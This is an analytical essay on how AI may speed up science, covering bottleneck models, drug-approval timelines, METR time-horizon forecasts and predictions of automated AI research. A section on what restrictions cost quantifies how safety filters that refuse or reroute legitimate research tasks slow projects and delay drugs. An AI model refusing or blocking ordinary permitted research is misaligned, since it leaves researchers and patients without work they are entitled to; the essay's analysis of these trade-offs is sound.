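Checking the AI's work can be slow. According to cpwalker, the autonomous research system Kosmos was 85% accurate at analysing data in 2025 but only 58% accurate at interpreting its combined results. A scientist using it would have saved time on the analysis but spent some of that time working out which interpretations to believe.

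Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds bottlenecks into the production function:

rate of progress = *ζ* × *Z*^φ × (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *Z* is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long people live with heart disease, *ζ* is a constant, and *r* is the amount of work done on each task. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ. For example, suppose two equally important tasks each start with an *r* of 1, and AI raises the *r* of one task without limit. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, so progress also rises without limit. If θ is −1, progress can at most double. If θ is minus infinity, progress doesn't change, because the slower task determines everything.

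Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. These estimates are based on differences between people on a team, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that much.

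A laboratory can reduce a bottleneck by moving money to it. In Jones's model with θ at −1, if AI becomes ten times as productive at tasks that take 80% of the budget, progress goes 4.9 times faster, compared with 3.6 under Amdahl's law. The maximum possible speedup rises from 5 times to 25 times, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. This helps only if money can speed up those tasks. Hiring more technicians gets more samples tested, but a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however much the laboratory spends.

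People account for about two thirds of spending on research and development. If all the machines in research became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would go only 2.25 times faster. If AI did only half of the machines' work and the microscopes and particle accelerators stayed as they were, the figure would be 1.44. Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now:

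| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These upper limits assume infinitely productive machines and θ = −1. Dario Amodei has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones's arithmetic implies that those geniuses could not make a field progress ten times faster if people still had to do half the tasks they do now. They could do so in mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but probably not in drug development or particle physics.

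Smaller gains would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

### Why Acemoglu and the optimists differ

Daron Acemoglu bases his low forecast of AI's economic benefits on the number of ordinary tasks that machines could take over. He leaves out changes to science, which optimists expect to produce most of the benefits. The two sides are therefore partly forecasting different things, and Acemoglu could be right about ordinary tasks even if AI transforms research.

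Forecasts also depend on the period they cover. New ideas take years to reach factories and hospitals, so even a big acceleration in research would add little to output in its first decade. But some economists who include research in their forecasts and look much further ahead still expect slow change because of bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers bottlenecks the main reason for the disagreement.

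In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They draw on American history, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automating a task helps mainly because the task then improves at the machines' pace. They estimate that if nobody had automated any more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

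Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues at the pace of the private business sector as a whole, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result mainly shows that nothing in the model limits growth once machines can do everything. The results also depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. They call this method "heroic" and mark their numbers as preliminary.

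Other models with bottlenecks predict larger speedups. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress in AI research can accelerate for a while before the tasks that only people can do hold it back.

This disagreement is mostly about how soon machines will take over the last few tasks, and much less about how well they will do the others. Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will stay hard to replace for about ten years. Someone who expects AI to provide capable robots and good scientific judgment by 2030 can accept all the equations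 here and still forecast a boom.

### Faster discovery and slower approval

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to get from the choice of a target to approval, with three years spent on discovery and nine on trials and review. (The total is within OpenAI's range of 10 to 15 years, but the split is only illustrative.) If AI made discovery ten times faster, discovery would take 0.3 years and the whole process 9.3 years. Even if discovery took no time, the process would still take nine years.

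AI can also shorten the other nine years, but probably by less. Saving ten weeks of paperwork on a clinical study, as Novo Nordisk did, shortens the 12 years by 1.6% at most.

Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years implies a tenfold speedup. To match it, the 12-year process of developing a drug would have to take about 14 months. According to cpwalker, Amodei acknowledges that regulation and the speed of the physical world will limit what AI can do. His prediction is much easier to defend if "progress" means understanding diseases and finding promising treatments than if it means approved medicines. Unless trials become much shorter, most medicines approved in the next nine years must already be in development.

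AI can increase the number of drugs a company gets approved each year without shortening the time each one takes. Suppose a company finds ten candidates a year, tests all ten in people, and wins approval for one. If AI lets it find 100 candidates a year but it can still afford to test only ten, it still gets about one new drug a year. If AI also helps it pick better candidates, so that one in five of those tested succeeds, it gets two. If instead it raises enough money to test all 100 at the old success rate, it gets ten. In each case a drug still takes more than nine years, so any extra approvals begin only after that delay.

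The model by Agrawal and colleagues suits the second question better. In it, scientific productivity is the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. Doubling any one term doubles the number of successes, even if the other three stay the same. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, because the law applies to the durations of successive steps, which add up, while their chances of success multiply. Choosing better molecules can therefore double the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive much sooner. The gains are limited, since a chance of success can't exceed 100%, and a company that finds more good candidates needs more money to test them.

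### What restrictions cost

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a filter slows research. Suppose a frontier model makes all of a researcher's tasks four times faster, but a filter sends 20% of them to a fallback model that makes them only twice as fast. The work then takes 0.8/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.3 of its original time, a speedup of about 3.3 times instead of four. A project that would have taken ten months with the unrestricted model takes twelve.

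If this happened throughout the three years of drug discovery in the example, discovery would take 0.9 years instead of 0.75, and the drug would reach patients about eight weeks later. That is a small share of a process that takes almost ten years. But for a drug that earns $1 billion a year until its patent expires, eight weeks are worth about $150 million, far more than the company's AI bill. Some patients may also be unable to wait that long.

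The loss grows if the best model improves and the fallback doesn't. Suppose a later model makes tasks 100 times faster, but the same 20% still go to a fallback that makes them twice as fast. The work as a whole then goes 9.3 times faster, and the blocked tasks take up nearly all the remaining time. If the fallback were always half as fast as the best model, the filter would never reduce the overall speed by more than a sixth. So if a filter keeps Opus 5 as its fallback, researchers lose more of the possible speedup each time Anthropic releases a better model.

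Blocking a single step slows a project far more than these averages suggest if the researcher has no other way to do it. In Benjamin Jones's function, when θ is negative, a project makes no progress if no work is done on one of its tasks. Most refusals are much less serious, because the researcher can do the step by hand or ask an open-weight model. If the 20% of tasks in the first example went back to unaided human speed, the project would still go 2.5 times faster than without AI. A refusal can stop the project if nobody could do the step by hand, as with searching 1.9 billion groups of proteins, or if a small laboratory has no toxicologist to replace the model.

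A biological attack is also a project with essential steps. Blocking a single step that the attacker can't do without the model may stop the attack, while blocking many textbook steps would hardly slow it. This is a good argument for narrow filters if the developer knows which steps are hard to replace, but some of those steps are probably also essential for making vaccines.

Chad Jones adds that bottlenecks may delay AI's benefits but bring forward its dangers. Faster growth requires improving nearly every link in a chain, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. A model that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a virology laboratory long before it helps anyone finish developing a drug.

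### More papers without more progress

All these calculations assume that doing research tasks faster produces more knowledge. It certainly produces more papers, but in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of papers can grow without a matching growth in knowledge. The number published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

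One such measure is how recent Nobel-winning work is. Of the discoveries that won a prize in 1970, 90% had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was 50%. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that the committees now take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of this kind has flaws, and they rely on several of them agreeing.

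Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When more are published, readers stick to famous work, and unusual ideas are more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, which discourages risky projects. If they are right, making papers easier to produce will make the problem worse. But if progress has slowed because ideas are getting harder to find, science needs more research effort, which AI can supply. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that explanation because new tools keep opening up new fields with easy discoveries.

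Both explanations are probably partly right, to degrees that vary by field. A drug that works in a trial doesn't depend on thousands of scientists noticing the paper about it. Progress in pure mathematics depends much more on people reading the results, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts already contain more proofs than mathematicians can read.

Errors also use up readers' time. Narayanan and Kapoor report that machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. Of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose Covid-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. AI can also find mistakes, but scientists have little incentive to look for them.

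The largest study of AI's effect on science found benefits for scientists and a possible drawback for science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

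Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by converting each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The narrowing seems to occur because scientists use AI most where data is plentiful. Popularity and funding priorities explained almost none of the narrowing.

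The study doesn't show that AI has made science as a whole 4.63% narrower. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and if AI helps scientists write three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even if each batch is more concentrated. The researchers also acknowledge that the study doesn't establish cause. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, though AI users' advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers.

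It also provides little evidence about today's language models, because most of the papers used older methods such as image-recognition networks. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* argues that language models may make the narrowing worse. They are good at producing papers in a style that reviewers already accept, which makes familiar kinds of study even easier to repeat.

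*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026), a study of more than a million papers, is more encouraging. It measures creativity by combining a paper's novelty with its citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity. Those that applied existing AI tools stood out for combining known ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new concepts. These results are compatible with the narrowing, since AI papers can be individually more creative and still concentrate on the same data. But one of the measures counts citations over ten years, so it can't yet cover papers written with current models.

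Evidence on papers that AI wrote itself is less favourable. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 AI-generated economics papers with human ones. Only seven beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. About a quarter of human papers would do so if the two qualities were unrelated, and more if they were positively correlated. Weaker ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap. An economist would have to read about 130 of the AI papers to find one of the seven. Until the ideas improve, generating more papers would mostly give economists more to read.

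Paper and citation counts are a poor measure of discoveries, and good evidence from working laboratories is scarce. In a widely reported 2024 paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that AI had greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data, so the paper is not evidence for or against AI speeding up discovery.

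Any narrowing may also be temporary. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models an AI that can fill gaps between known results but cannot go far beyond them. If scientists know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, the AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. In the model, scientists choose how far from existing knowledge to work, knowing that doctors and other users will combine their discoveries with the AI's predictions.

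Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist without AI would choose a question ten units away. If the AI can bridge only two units, the scientist ignores it. If it can bridge seven, the scientist may choose a less ambitious question seven units away, because the AI can then fill the whole gap. If it can bridge 15, the scientist can choose a more ambitious question than they would without AI. Novelty therefore falls as AI goes from weak to moderate and rises once it is strong.

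Gans considers even the fall in novelty efficient, because users get reliable answers across the whole gap. That conclusion depends on his assumption that the AI makes no mistakes within its range. Real AI models do make mistakes, and scientists who have to check the answers may stay close to familiar results for longer than he predicts, because mistakes are easier to spot there.

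## Forecasts of research at and above human level

Most forecasts of automated research start from a measurement of what models can do now and assume that a trend will continue. Forecasters have relied most on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

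METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

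GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The horizon was 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026.

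METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent doublings have been faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives two estimates of the current doubling time, 4 months and 4.5 months. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research.

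### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The set of tasks it introduced in January 2026 had only 31 that took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November it added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

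Horizons are much shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so these two points fix the rest of it:

odds of success = 16 hours / length of task

The odds of success are four to one (80%) on a four-hour task and 16 to one (94%) on a one-hour task. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

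Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the easier increase came between GPT-4 and o1, so the doublings since then are probably more impressive than the earlier ones.

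### From two days to a month

A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the 16 hours of Mythos Preview. Ten is 2 to the power 3.3, so reaching it takes about 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months at four months each and 23 months at seven. For 80% success, the horizon has to grow from four hours to 160, which takes 5.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, models would reach a working month on these dates:

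| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% success | February 2028 | June 2029 |

These dates are based on the assumption that software tasks can stand in for research. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways METR acknowledges they are unrealistic. For example, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer to the project. Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster, in which case METR's 160-hour task might take an expert only two days.

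The trend also has to continue. In April, Kokotajlo thought full automation of coding would require an 80% horizon of about a year, down from his earlier estimate of three years. Going from four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings. These would take three years at four months each, but about two years if the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call disagreement over the required horizon a huge weakness of the method, and add that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

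Finally, a 50% horizon is useful only if failing half the time is acceptable. It may be acceptable for a proof, because a checker can reject failed attempts and the model can try again, though retrying helps less than the percentage suggests. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, it would have solved only about two thirds of them. In a project without a checker, failures also compound. If a project has five stages of a month each, and each stage has a 50% chance of success, all five succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 33% if each has an 80% chance.

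### Horizons on real research tasks

Figures from inside the companies suggest that the test tasks considerably overstate the models' abilities. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR had measured about 16 hours for a model from the spring.

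At 80% success, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor stays the same and the horizon doubles every four months, the dates in the table are about 20 months too early for real research. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, they are nearly three years too early.

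Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest faster progress. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. The horizon at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. However, the kinds of task that researchers delegate may have changed over that period, and success rates vary widely between them. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

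AI's performance on real research therefore seems to be some way behind its performance on the benchmark, but is probably improving at a similar rate. This makes the later dates more believable than the earlier ones, unless AI itself speeds up the trend.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

The forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and says it is making strong progress towards one that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Alignment means making models do what people intend.) This is a company target with no probability attached, and it could be met by a system that furthers progress while people still do much of the work.

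The AI Futures Project defines its milestones more strictly, by what a company would choose to give up. In April it forecast an Automated Coder, and in November it moved on to two more demanding milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi largely accepts the reasoning but thinks the dates are a little early.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
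|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI researcher | It can further progress on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (target) |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 (AI Futures Project); under 50% for 2027 (Zvi) |
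| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |

A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers were still valuable, because the test is only whether losing them would hurt less than losing its coding AIs. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. An Automated Coder would correspond to an answer of about 100%.

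The Superhuman AI Researcher could be superhuman in speed and volume without being superhuman in quality. A company might prefer a million fast agents with mediocre ideas to a hundred brilliant people who have to write all their own code.

Much of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from forecasters predicting different milestones. A model might complete month-long software tasks in 2027 and still be unable to run a project for a year. A company could stop needing human AI researchers some years before a hospital could stop needing medical scientists, who also have to work with patients and equipment. Any effect on the growth of science would come later still, and new medicines would also have to wait for trials. This is one reason economists such as Jones and Tonetti, whose simulations run to 2075, can sound much more cautious than people who forecast AI research alone.

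All the AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That assumption may be wrong, since OpenAI has paused training twice this year and Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks.

### The report that moved the dates

In November, Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027, mainly because of a METR report published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

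Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting this forward. Extending the recent improvement in models' research taste (their judgment about which experiments are worth running) gives a date of July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their productivity gains give mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks because they share much of their evidence, and a good deal of it comes from one company.

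The employees' estimates deserve particular suspicion. According to The Indian Express, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while measured progress only doubled. Either they exaggerated or other parts of the work held them back, and in both cases their estimates are a poor guide to the speed of research.

The AI Futures Project's own detailed model gives the earliest date, February 2027, but this is the least convincing of the estimates. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at under 4%. The forecasters got the new date by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Those futures were already unusual, and a model that gave what happened such a low probability may also be wrong about what comes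 next. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and that their analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary.

METR is also uncertain about its estimate and wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that Anthropic didn't simply increase the computing power it used for training faster than before. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Anthropic said the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors.

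Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not but far from absurd, which seems about right on this evidence. The report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weak one for moving a median forecast by three years, since a shift based on one report could be reversed by another.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have made large errors in both directions. Progress has mostly been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. This is not a terrible miss, because *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028 at the time.

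Cotra underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, 12 hours in February would become about 68 hours in December. METR can't use its January tasks to check whether the horizon has grown that much, because measurements with them are unreliable above 16 hours, but by March Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

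Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low, if METR is right. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His forecast was roughly correct if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range. METR's central estimate puts the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on many of the scenario's other measures has been slower than it predicted.

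These errors don't show that forecasters are consistently too cautious or too optimistic. The forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate. In one case progress ran at two thirds or three quarters of the predicted pace, and in the other the horizon was perhaps two or three times the predicted one. The forecasts of research speed matter more here, but they depended on quantities that nobody had measured, and forecasters revised their predictions by years when a measurement arrived.

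### Which fields are likely to come first

These forecasts are mostly about software and AI research. The order in which AI would reach human level across the sciences is inferred from how quickly and cheaply researchers in each field can check a result, since models improve fastest where they can make many attempts and learn which ones worked.

| Field | What checks a result | Likely time for one check |
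|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | Proof checkers and test programs | Seconds to a day |
| Software and AI research | Tests and training runs | Minutes to weeks |
| Analysis of existing data | Data held back from the model | Minutes to days |
| Design of proteins and small molecules | Laboratory assays | Days to weeks |
| Medicine and ecology | Trials and long observation | Months to years |

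Mathematics is already well ahead. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to shorten November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. That is still far too long to read comfortably, but a shorter proof gives mathematicians a better chance of finding the main idea. A program can also measure a proof's length, so a model can get better at shortening proofs by trial and error.

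AI research probably comes next, partly because AI developers need it themselves, but models are weak at the judgment it requires. METR's November update also included more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other abilities continued to improve exponentially. So even within a field, models will probably solve well-defined problems first, run whole projects later, and choose good research directions last.

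Models will probably move quickly from human-level to superhuman research where results are easy to check, because there they don't depend on human examples. In mathematics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year after OpenAI's mistaken claim about the Erdős problems, although a mathematician guided the proof. Where each check takes months, models will learn mainly from what people have written and from a small number of checked results. In those fields, they may exceed good specialists in speed and breadth almost from the start, but only match them in quality for years before clearly surpassing them.

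Some developments could change the order. A computer simulation accurate enough to replace a laboratory test would move a field up the table, as protein-structure prediction has done for parts of biology. Robots that can handle unfamiliar equipment would help laboratory science more than another improvement in reasoning. And biologists whose questions are sent to an older model won't get the newest model's abilities, so in virology and toxicology a model may be able to do the research well before most researchers can use it.
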